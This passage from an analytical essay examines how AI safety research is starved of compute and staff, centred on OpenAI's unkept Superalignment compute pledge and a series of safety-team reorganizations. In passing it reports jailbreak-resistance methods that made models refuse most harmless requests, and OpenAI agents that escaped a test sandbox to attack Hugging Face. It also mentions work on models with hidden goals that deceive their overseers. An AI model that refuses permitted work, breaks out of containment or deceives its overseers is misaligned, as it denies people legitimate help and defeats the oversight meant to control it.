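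People also have to judge whether a benchmark measures safety. In one test, Chen and colleagues had agents improve a single benchmark for resistance to hidden instructions. The best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 2 percent on a second, but made the model worse on a third (−12 percent). In similar tests on jailbreaks, many of the highest-scoring methods made the model refuse more. In the worst case, it answered only 6 percent of harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this and set a minimum of 58 percent. They also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. New or rare failures have no benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimize until someone recognizes the problem and finds a way to measure it.

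The evidence on whether people should choose the agents' directions is mixed. In April, Anthropic found that agents made much more progress when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. In August, 30 runs that each started from one researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. The August agents used a newer model, had a literature survey, and started from complete proposals instead of hints, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

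Neither study tested open-ended research, where agents have no score to measure their progress. Anthropic chose weak supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are much less neat. Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, had made a similar distinction in March. He expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work, such as training sparse autoencoders and running benchmarks, within 6 to 12 months. He did not expect it to replace people within 18 months at turning a vague worry, such as deceptive alignment, into a testable question. For that work he expected perhaps a twofold gain from using AI as a sparring partner, though he said the quantitative evidence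 was thin. He concluded that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity and invest in researchers with good judgment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar division based on how people could check the work. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where experiments expose mistakes, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual work is harder to automate because people check it mainly by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which existing work is good. He still expects automated experiments to help by testing ways of evaluating AI research. On this view, agents will make empirical agendas compute-limited while conceptual agendas are still staff-limited.

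### Losing a workforce in one meeting

Agents change how a budget cut affects a team. The table compares team B with and without agents, assuming the agents do their share of every project.

| Change | Projects per month, people only | Projects per month, with agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3.3 |
| Half the GPUs | 2 | 1.7 |
| Half the staff | 1 | 3.3 |

Before it used agents, team B had spare GPUs and could lose half of them without harm, but with agents the same cut halves its output. Anthropic's executives discuss compute every day, and Kahn reported quarterly reviews at OpenAI. At either lab, managers could remove most of a team's labor in one allocation round without dismissing anyone.

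The last row supports the opposite argument. A hiring freeze or a wave of resignations that halved team B would once have halved its output, but with agents the four people left could still supervise 3.3 projects. Those four would have to include someone who knows which results to distrust, because agents can't yet replace that person. Outsiders benefit too, because the code for both Anthropic studies is public. A university group with $18,000 could attempt an experiment on the scale of the weak-supervision one, at least on models with public weights.

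Compute cuts are also easier to reverse than staff cuts. The August agents started each round from scratch and relied on a saved file of what they had tried, so a team that got its compute back could resume close to where it stopped. A researcher who has left for another company may not return, and a replacement needs months to learn the work.

A team's exposure to compute cuts therefore depends on how many people it keeps. If a lab halved team B's GPUs, eight researchers could drop the agents, do the work themselves and still finish 2 projects a month. If the team had already shrunk to four, it could finish only 1. A lab that uses agents to get through a hiring freeze gives up this fallback, which leaves the team dependent on the next compute decision.

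Spending figures may not reveal the risk. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of AI research spending, the part that goes to things like compute instead of wages. At $2.50 per GPU-hour and $150 per researcher-hour, GPUs would account for only about 16 percent of team B's spending, both before and after agents made the team compute-bound.

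## A compute promise that was not kept: OpenAI's Superalignment team

Anthropic's agent experiments of 2026 resemble a plan that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out at OpenAI nearly three years earlier. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the two men would lead a new team, with four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team would build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. OpenAI also promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It closed the team in May 2024. People who worked on the team or close to it said it had received far less than 20 percent.

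### Why the plan depended on compute

Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research, because that could multiply output by 100 or 1,000. An AI workforce would also grow much faster than a human one, since expanding it only takes more GPUs.

In August 2023 Leike gave Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, examples of work that would benefit from compute before that point. People could judge a model's work better if they spent more compute on AI assistants, and researchers could run an automatic interpretation method on the whole of the largest model. But he also said that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale. A shortage of ideas therefore limited at least part of the agenda in 2023, and OpenAI could have justified a small allocation in the first year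 if it had raised the amount as the methods improved.

Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the Superalignment team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and OpenAI was also recruiting machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment.

The promise also helped OpenAI keep staff. Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool" in an interview with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for their April 2026 New Yorker article about Sam Altman. thezvi quotes the article's passages on Superalignment in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz reported that in the spring of 2023 Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued for an in-house team instead. They put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars. OpenAI got the retention benefit immediately but could spread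 the cost over four years.

### What 20 percent could mean

OpenAI gave no schedule or unit of measurement. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

To see how far apart these are, suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supply 100 units of compute a year. The last column of the table gives the amount due by 17 May 2024, when Leike publicly criticized the company, 317 days into the first year. This assumes that OpenAI would have provided each year's compute at a steady rate.

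| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due by 17 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 17.3 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.9 |

The totals differ fourfold because the 20 percent could refer to one year's use of the chips or to four years'. The amounts due by May 2024 differ twentyfold. Kahn's source mentioned the back-loaded schedule to show how loose the wording was, and did not claim that OpenAI had planned it.

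Because the pledge covered 20 percent of the compute "secured to date," the amount also stayed fixed while the company grew. Leike told Wiblin that the phrase included all the compute OpenAI could use at the time, plus everything it had on order. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023. If that was roughly the amount secured in July, 20 percent was 20,000 H100s, which would have been 5 percent of OpenAI's compute a year later and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. Counting the orders would make the base larger, but even tripling it would raise the last figure to only 3.5 percent. Many people understood the pledge to be more generous. Wiblin, for example, introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources.

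It was also unclear who would receive the compute. In the announcement's opening lines, OpenAI promised it "to this effort", directly after introducing the new team. Further down, OpenAI dedicated it to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, Superalignment might develop a method, and a team that was better at scaling might then use most of the compute on it. So a small compute budget for Superalignment doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. That also depends on how much compute other teams used for aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI has not published.

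### Refusals, and the loss of a sponsor

All of Kahn's roughly six sources said the team never had close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Because that base was fixed, the company's later growth can't explain the gap. The flex compute that executives refused would have added to a quarterly budget already far smaller than the pledge suggested.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, but a sixth said it had troubled the team from the start. Sutskever, then a board member, had voted for the dismissal. Most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part, and the company took Altman back. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, although he didn't formally leave OpenAI until the following May. Kahn's sources denied reports that he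 was still leading the team remotely and said he no longer had access to its work.

Both versions can be partly true, because a summer shortage could have worsened in the winter. But they differ on how much of the shortage Sutskever's standing explains. If losing him had been the main cause, the team should have had close to its promised share between July and November, while he was still chief scientist and in good standing. None of the sources described such a period. His presence probably made refusals less frequent, but it didn't get the team its promised 20 percent.

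According to Farrow and Marantz, Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. They give no date for this exchange in the passage that thezvi quotes. If their account is right, it counts heavily against the idea that OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, since Murati could have told Leike about such a plan.

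### The first public complaint

Leike wrote on X, 317 days after the pledge, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that the research was getting harder and harder to do. "Past few months" fits the accounts of the five sources who saw things worsen after the board crisis better than it fits a shortage that was equally bad from the beginning.

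Compute was only one of his complaints. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He also thought that OpenAI had come to put products ahead of safety culture. So his resignation doesn't show that he would have stayed if he had got the GPUs.

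Nine months earlier, Leike had told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that the team could get more compute if it used up its 20 percent and had a good plan for using more. He added that if aligning superintelligence only required asking for more GPUs, "we've mostly won". In practice, the team, led by OpenAI's head of alignment and its chief scientist, couldn't get the amount the company had already announced.

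Few of the people who knew this could safely speak about it. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both. OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back a former employee's equity if that person criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the provision, that he hadn't known about it, and that the company was already changing its exit paperwork. The threat may still have kept people quiet, since nobody who signed could know that OpenAI wouldn't act on it.

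### The reported share of 1 to 2 percent

Kahn established that the team got far less than 20 percent, but he did not publish a figure. Farrow and Marantz published one almost two years later. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told them that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute.

If OpenAI's compute during those ten months was about what it had secured by July 2023, this amounts to 0.9 to 1.7 units on the scale in the table. That is a twentieth to a tenth of what 20 percent a year would have provided, and a fifth to two fifths of what 5 percent a year would have provided. It also matches the back-loaded schedules exactly, so OpenAI could have provided this little compute without violating the literal wording of its promise.

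The quality of the chips may have made the gap larger. A researcher on the team told Farrow and Marantz that most of the team's compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. If an old chip does half as much work as a new one, a team with 2 percent of the chips, all of them old, would have only about 1 percent of the company's computing power. It isn't clear whether the four people counted chips or computing power, so the published range may already include this effect.

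The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for activities that made money, which OpenAI disputes. There could be other reasons for putting a research team on an old cluster. For example, a company about to train a large model will want its newest chips in one place. The team would have had slower chips either way, but the motive matters for judging whether executives were treating safety research worse than other research. That judgment would also require knowing what other research teams received, and Farrow and Marantz's sources were describing only their own team.

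Accounts from four people with a grievance are weaker evidence than an internal allocation record, and some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be fully independent. Still, the four agree with Kahn's sources on the size of the gap and with Leike on its effects.

One or two percent was still a lot of hardware by ordinary research standards. Of 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would be 1,000 to 2,000, or 40 to 80 for each of the roughly 25 people left on the team at the end. At that rate, the team would have had enough chip time for all of Gemma Scope within a day and a half. But the budget was small for the team's plan, which called for running methods across OpenAI's largest models and eventually running many automated researchers at once.

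The shortage therefore became public in stages:

| Date | Event | Time since the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the pledge | none |
| Summer 2023 or later | Executives begin refusing requests, unknown to outsiders | uncertain |
| 17 May 2024 | Leike complains publicly about compute | 10 months |
| 21 May 2024 | Kahn reports the small budget and the refusals | 10 months |
| April 2026 | Farrow and Marantz report a share of 1 to 2 percent | 33 months |

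Nobody has published a date for the first refusal. Based on the sixth source's account, it could have come as early as the team's first quarter. If so, outsiders did not know about the shortage for most of the team's existence.

### What the team still published

The team kept producing research. In December 2023 it released a paper on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, which Kahn describes as a success. Anthropic gave its agents the same problem in 2026. The team's interpretability group also trained its large sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, which required substantial compute and access to the model.

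Kahn's source said that the lack of compute stymied the team's more ambitious ideas, but did not name them. Judging from the published work and Leike's interviews, they probably included full-scale interpretability, repeated training of misaligned models, and large numbers of automated researchers. The sparse autoencoder covered only one layer of GPT-4, whereas Leike had talked to Wiblin about interpreting a whole network automatically. OpenAI had also planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment, which would take repeated training runs, preferably on large models. Some of this work may have been waiting for better methods, as Leike had said in 2023, and might not have gone ahead in the first year even with ten times the compute.

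Publication lists are a poor way to detect this kind of loss because they leave out the experiments a team couldn't run. The Superalignment team published papers it could finish with the chips it had, so an outsider who counted its papers in early 2024 would have seen a productive group.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It first gave a substantial answer that summer, after five US senators wrote to Altman. In the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not, what the actual percentage was. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety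 in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Bloomberg's account includes no figure for current spending.

Altman wrote on X the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that "as we said last july" OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". He was right that the company had never reserved the compute for a single team. But the 2023 announcement had dedicated it to aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to existing safety work on current models like ChatGPT. Leike likewise told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks and watching for abuse would continue alongside ChatGPT while his team worked on problems that didn't exist yet. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI could count compute spent on the safety of current models toward its promise to work on aligning superintelligence.

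Altman also left out "secured to date", which on its face would make the promise much larger, a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. It isn't clear from Bloomberg's summary of Kwon's reply whether the company meant that.

In 2026, after the New Yorker article appeared, an OpenAI alignment researcher who posts as roon offered a different defense. In a post quoted by thezvi, roon wrote that OpenAI still had an alignment team and that few of the company's research programs were larger or more "compute rich". Roon added that when OpenAI dissolves a particular team, the reason usually has more to do with the people than with the team's function. Asked whether colleagues were still working on existential safety, roon said they were doing so as much as the original Superalignment team had, for example by looking for deceptive behavior and using models' chains of thought to supervise them.

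Roon has firsthand knowledge and an obvious interest in defending the team. The statement concerns 2026, so it doesn't contradict reports about 2023 and 2024. It also includes no number, and because OpenAI has grown, a program can have a lot of compute and still have a small share of the company's total. One percent of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 is about 17,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to the 20,000 in the 2023 pledge and, if the four people were right, roughly 10 times what Superalignment had.

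Thezvi accepts that OpenAI does worthwhile alignment work but considers most of it "mundane", meaning that it improves the behavior of present and near-future models and might or might not help with far more capable ones. He doubts that even Superalignment was on a path to controlling superintelligence. More compute would not resolve his objection, which is to the choice of research. However, someone who shares his view would count only part of the alignment team's compute toward the 2023 pledge, while roon would presumably count nearly all of it.

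### Evidence from the Musk trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, and several of the company's former leaders testified. Musk accused Altman of betraying promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), and warned them to keep to the claim that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether the company had kept its promise on compute.

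Murati's recorded testimony, which the court heard on 6 May, is the closest the trial came to the people who made the allocation decisions. She complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). This makes it slightly more plausible that Altman could announce a commitment that his chief technology officer considered unrealistic. But she was talking about his dealings with executives, she had since founded a competing company, and she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

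The four-year pledge runs until July 2027. Under the back-loaded schedule, OpenAI would owe 14 to 17 of the 20 units in the year that began in July 2026. By the earlier estimates, that is about 1 percent of the compute it had at the end of 2025. The company could now easily supply that much, but nobody outside it could tell whether it had done so without a published breakdown of its compute.

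## Reorganizations and departures: how staff-limited work loses support

When OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, it moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Over the next two years or so, the company reorganized at least four more groups that worked on the risks of advanced AI, and each time the staff got new managers or new work. Most of these groups depended less on chips than on experienced people, a leader who could defend the work, and executives who would listen to the results.

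### Why labs move researchers before they dismiss them

Companies tend to keep research budgets steadier than other kinds of investment, and economists attribute much of this to the staff. A large part of a research budget pays specialists, and much of what they know exists only in their heads. When they leave, the company loses that knowledge and has to find and train replacements if it wants to resume the work, whereas it loses nothing comparable by postponing a new building.

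Suppose a lab dismisses a researcher and decides a year later to restart the project. If finding a successor takes four months, and the successor then works at half speed for six, the project loses seven researcher-months in addition to the year it was stopped. If the lab had moved the researcher to another team for that year, it could move them back and lose perhaps a month while they caught up.

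These costs protect a researcher's job but not the research agenda. Someone who has spent two years testing models for dangerous abilities knows a great deal that a team training or selling models can use. The lab can therefore end that research and move the person to such a team, and it has little reason to dismiss anyone just because its priorities have changed.

### How an agenda shrinks without dismissals

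Before team B used AI agents, its 8 researchers finished 2 projects a month, each taking 4 researcher-months. If the lab had closed the team then and spread its members across other groups, work on the agenda would have stopped unless their new managers let them continue it.

A merger is less visible, because the team may keep its name and all 8 researchers and change only its manager. But the new manager also runs other work and may need their help with it. Suppose she asks them to prepare the safety tests for model releases, which takes 12 researcher-months per release. With two releases a year, this uses 24 of the team's 96 researcher-months and leaves enough for 1.5 projects a month. With six releases, it uses 72, and the team's own output falls to half a project a month.

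A lab can also give a leader a new title without a team. The organization chart then still lists someone responsible for the subject, but nobody does the work the team used to do.

Unfilled vacancies work more slowly. If a share a of the team leaves each month and the lab replaces a share r of the leavers, a team that starts with N₀ people has, after t months,

N = N₀(1 − a(1 − r))^t

With 2 percent of its staff leaving each month, team B stays at 8 people if the lab replaces everyone and shrinks to about 6 in a year if it replaces nobody. A senior sponsor can get approval to fill a vacancy or stop a closure, so the team becomes more exposed to all the other changes when the sponsor leaves.

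### The resignations of 2024

The largest quantified loss came through resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. That August he told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained. If the departures began in January, as Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) suggests, the group lost about 7.6 percent of its members a month. At that rate, with no replacements, team B would have 3 people after a year.

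Kokotajlo had left four months before he gave the estimate, but Goldman names Sutskever, Leike and eight others who had resigned. If these ten and Kokotajlo all belonged to the original 30, they make up 11 of the 14 departures, so his estimate is plausible. The estimate covers only the original group, not anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record but did not offer another number.

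Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He could not speak for all of them, but his own explanation was that OpenAI had turned toward products, that researchers who wanted to publish on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over publication. He also pointed to the board crisis of November 2023, when three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The safety staff lost sponsors on the board as well as Sutskever's support inside the company.

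He was a critic who had already quit, and he admitted that he had considered leaving before the crisis. Still, his account explains why this kind of decline is hard to see. Journalists covered Leike's resignation within days, but each of the other departures could look like an ordinary job change, and the total became public only when a former insider counted them.

Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where, in Goldman's paraphrase, they "are permitted to work on similar projects", so their research continued only as long as a new manager allowed it. Kokotajlo also thought that majority opinion and employees' incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable inside the company. If he was right, each resignation made it slightly harder for the remaining safety researchers to persuade their colleagues.

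The departures hurt OpenAI more than they hurt the field. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the eight, went to Anthropic, where he co-wrote the August 2026 study in which AI agents worked on ten alignment failures. Leike had also gone there, and worked on the weak-supervision experiment. A research agenda that depends mainly on a few people can move with them if their next employer has the chips and wants to pursue it.

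### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

On 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage published an announcement that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He was senior advisor for AGI readiness, and his team advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Meyer (2024) reported the news the next day in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

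In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gave three main reasons for leaving. He lacked time for research he considered important, and OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too restrictive for him. He wanted to be more impartial about the industry than an employee can be. And he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*.

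His exit is weak evidence that OpenAI deprived the team of resources. He recommended working at the company in most cases and considered some publishing limits reasonable, having helped to write them. But like Kokotajlo, who left as a critic of the company, he described publication review as a burden on researchers. Review especially affects conceptual and policy teams, because most of what they produce is writing.

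When Brundage left, OpenAI disbanded his team. It moved the economic research group under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and distributed the other members among existing teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was then building. One reassigned researcher, who had worked closely with Brundage on dangerous-capability evaluations and the governance of AI agents, later resigned too, telling colleagues that the company no longer had a place for that kind of work.

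Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months. Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead it. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed the team "in recent weeks" and transferred its seven employees. OpenAI confirmed this to TechCrunch and attributed it to routine reorganization (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became "chief futurist", with the job of studying how AI would change the world.

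Closing the team may not have been a loss to alignment research. Ropek quotes OpenAI describing the team's purpose as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, the team mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, and OpenAI called it a support function. If the second description better matches the members' daily work, the closure ended few or no experiments.

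The projects that came from AGI Readiness lost their original team in October 2024 and, if Mission Alignment took them on as planned, their second in early 2026. In July 2026, about five months after becoming chief futurist, Achiam told colleagues that he too was leaving. Even if OpenAI found a new owner for every project, both people who had led them were gone.

### Safety under a research executive

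Achiam's announcement came in the same week as a larger change. On 10 July 2026, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganization. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

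Chen gave coordination as the reason. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster, release cycles had become much shorter, and the demands on safety kept increasing. He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

That is a serious argument for a group whose results depend on leadership attention. An evaluator who reports to the executive in charge of research may hear about a new model months before one in a separate department. Glaese, who took over the safety teams, had also run alignment research and already understood their work.

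The change could also weaken them. When safety and research have separate heads, a disagreement about a launch can reach the executive above both, but if one person runs both, she can settle it herself and her superiors may never learn about it. Chen's memo also describes the conditions of the team B example, in which more frequent releases leave less time for other work. Unless OpenAI also hired, safety staff probably spent more of their time on the next model and less on problems that no current model has.

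In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. Repeated changes do their own harm, because each new manager has to learn what the teams are doing before he or she can defend it. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the groups responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization.

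Turnover among the leaders had been high for two years. Heidecke had taken over in 2024 from Lilian Weng, who left to co-found a company. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reports that Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage. Axios reports that Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, left in July 2026, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. When OpenAI fills such a post internally, as it did with Jain, another group loses a senior member.

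One of Axios' sources called that summer's wave of executive exits, which also included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. The source was describing the company's leadership in general. Axios reported the safety departures separately and didn't attribute them to poor performance.

Greg Brockman told reporters in July that he had focused on compute and building models the year before, and was now focused on what he calls the "compute-powered economy". Axios' sources said he was meeting more customers and teams than ever, and Zeff reported that he was taking on sales and marketing in addition to products. The safety teams had a new route to decision-makers, but at least one of them, Brockman, had more demands on his time.

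### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed severe risks and designed countermeasures to them. In July 2024, the company moved Aleksander Madry, who ran the team, to a job on AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety.

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave responsibility for biological risk and for cybersecurity to separate senior people in existing teams, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" before its stock-market listing, and the change came after Altman asked employees to cut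 back on "side quests".

On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) shows that the company gave the same statement to a second outlet. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

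These later articles all repeat one original report, so they don't make it any more reliable. But the two sides agree on most of the facts, including that several senior people are each responsible for one kind of risk. They disagree about whether these people still form a team, which depends on who compares the risks with one another.

That comparison is a large part of the job. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test. The attack involved both hacking skill and a failure of control, and a cybersecurity specialist could assess the first and miss the second. Under the arrangement OpenAI described, Jain combines the assessments while also running the rest of the safety organization. Unless she has staff for it, work that once had a team's time would now depend on one manager's attention. Constantin similarly writes that no single team now has the whole picture.

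Splitting the team may still improve each assessment, since a biologist who works beside other biologists hears about new methods sooner. It may also protect the testing of current models, which the company needs for every launch. Work that belongs to no single subject, such as noticing a danger nobody has listed yet, is most at risk.

The head of the team, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, also changed roles. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to the Italian news agency Adnkronos (*OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*). Unlike Achiam's title, this assignment is close to the work he did before. The question is speculative, and it may even get more of a senior person's time now than it did when he was running a whole team.

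### What outsiders learned, and when

| Group | People | Stated reason | Where the work went | Time until the press reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety staff, 2024 | about 30, falling to 16 | None from OpenAI; Kokotajlo blamed the turn to products | Some to other teams, some to Anthropic | Days for the leaders, up to 8 months for the total |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Unclear | The leader wanted independence and freedom to publish | Chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams | 1 day |
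| Mission Alignment, early 2026 | 6 or 7 | Routine reorganization | Unclear | Weeks |
| Safety teams, July 2026 | Unclear | Faster releases needed closer coordination | Same teams, under a research executive | Days |
| Preparedness, July 2026 | Unclear | Streamlining; OpenAI denies closing the team | Leaders for each type of risk, under Jain | About two and a half weeks |

The press learned about most of these changes within weeks, because staff know when their manager changes and some of them talk to reporters. It took far longer to learn how little compute Superalignment had received. Reporters named the new managers but seldom the questions that people had stopped working on. In February 2026, for example, readers could learn that seven people had moved, but not what work they had left unfinished.

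Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published its reasons for moving away from sparse autoencoders, so other researchers could dispute them or continue the research. OpenAI's statements explained how the company had rearranged its staff, which gave outside researchers nothing comparable to respond to or build on.

The five cases also vary too much to support a single explanation. AGI Readiness ended when its leader left on good terms. Heidecke left after his teams had already moved under Glaese. In early 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment and kept its leader, who resigned a few months later. The number of cases and the gradual loss of experienced people could be evidence that OpenAI has been steadily dismantling its long-term safety work, but they could also be the result of a fast-growing company reorganizing everything, since it changed its heads of sales and operations in the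 same summer. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many researchers now work on long-term alignment, which can't be inferred from the reorganizations.

### Engineers for security in 2026

In the same summer, labs moved people into security, one kind of safety work. Brockman told Stratechery that every company should treat AI's new hacking abilities as a "proactive incident", which means responding as if an attack had already begun. OpenAI responded by transferring a quarter of its production engineers, who used the new Astra model to look for weaknesses in the company's running systems, checked which ones were real, and then used the model to help fix them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, roughly 3 percent of its staff at the end of September.

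Brockman did not say how many production engineers OpenAI has. If there were 1,000, the move involved 250 people, ten times as many as were left on Superalignment when it closed. Anthropic's transfer was six times that size. These comparisons show how quickly a lab can find staff once executives decide a problem is urgent. Moving engineers who already know the company's systems mostly avoids the slow recruitment and long training that limit research.

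The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked why OpenAI had not done this earlier, since it had talked publicly about AI-enabled hacking in February. Brockman answered that weaker models would have found much less, and that some of the company's best engineers had built a much more secure sandbox, an isolated environment for running AI agents, earlier in the year. His first answer doesn't fully address the objection. A company doesn't need a frontier model to check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, and the agents had reached Hugging Face from such an environment.

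Exploratory alignment research probably gained something indirectly. A better sandbox makes it easier to approve experiments that need a safe place to run, such as deliberately training deceptive models or letting agents work unsupervised for days. Brockman also said that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. If executives believe that, alignment teams have a stronger case when they ask for people or for a delay.

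But the engineers went to protect the company's systems. Someone who keeps a service running can close a security hole within days, but would need much longer to learn how to test whether a model has a hidden goal. The transfers therefore did little to ease the shortage of experienced researchers that limits conceptual work and much of evaluation. They may even have taken people whom other alignment projects needed. Gemma Scope, for example, depended on skilled infrastructure engineers, who are also needed for security work.

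Security work also has advantages over exploratory work when managers assign staff. An attack is a specific event, and engineers can list the weaknesses they have found and count how many they have fixed. A researcher who asks how a future model might come to deceive its overseers has no similar incident or count to show. The clearest sign that such questions gained support in these months is Scandinaro's new assignment on self-improving AI, which involves one senior person who had been leading a team a few weeks before.

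## Which kind of agenda can be starved most quietly

The press learned about most of OpenAI's reorganizations within weeks, but took ten months to learn that Superalignment was short of compute and 33 months to learn roughly how short. That difference suggests that compute-limited research is the easiest kind for a lab to starve quietly, without an announcement, closure or dismissal. A lab can do this without planning to harm the agenda, by finding a more urgent use for the same chips every quarter.

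The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

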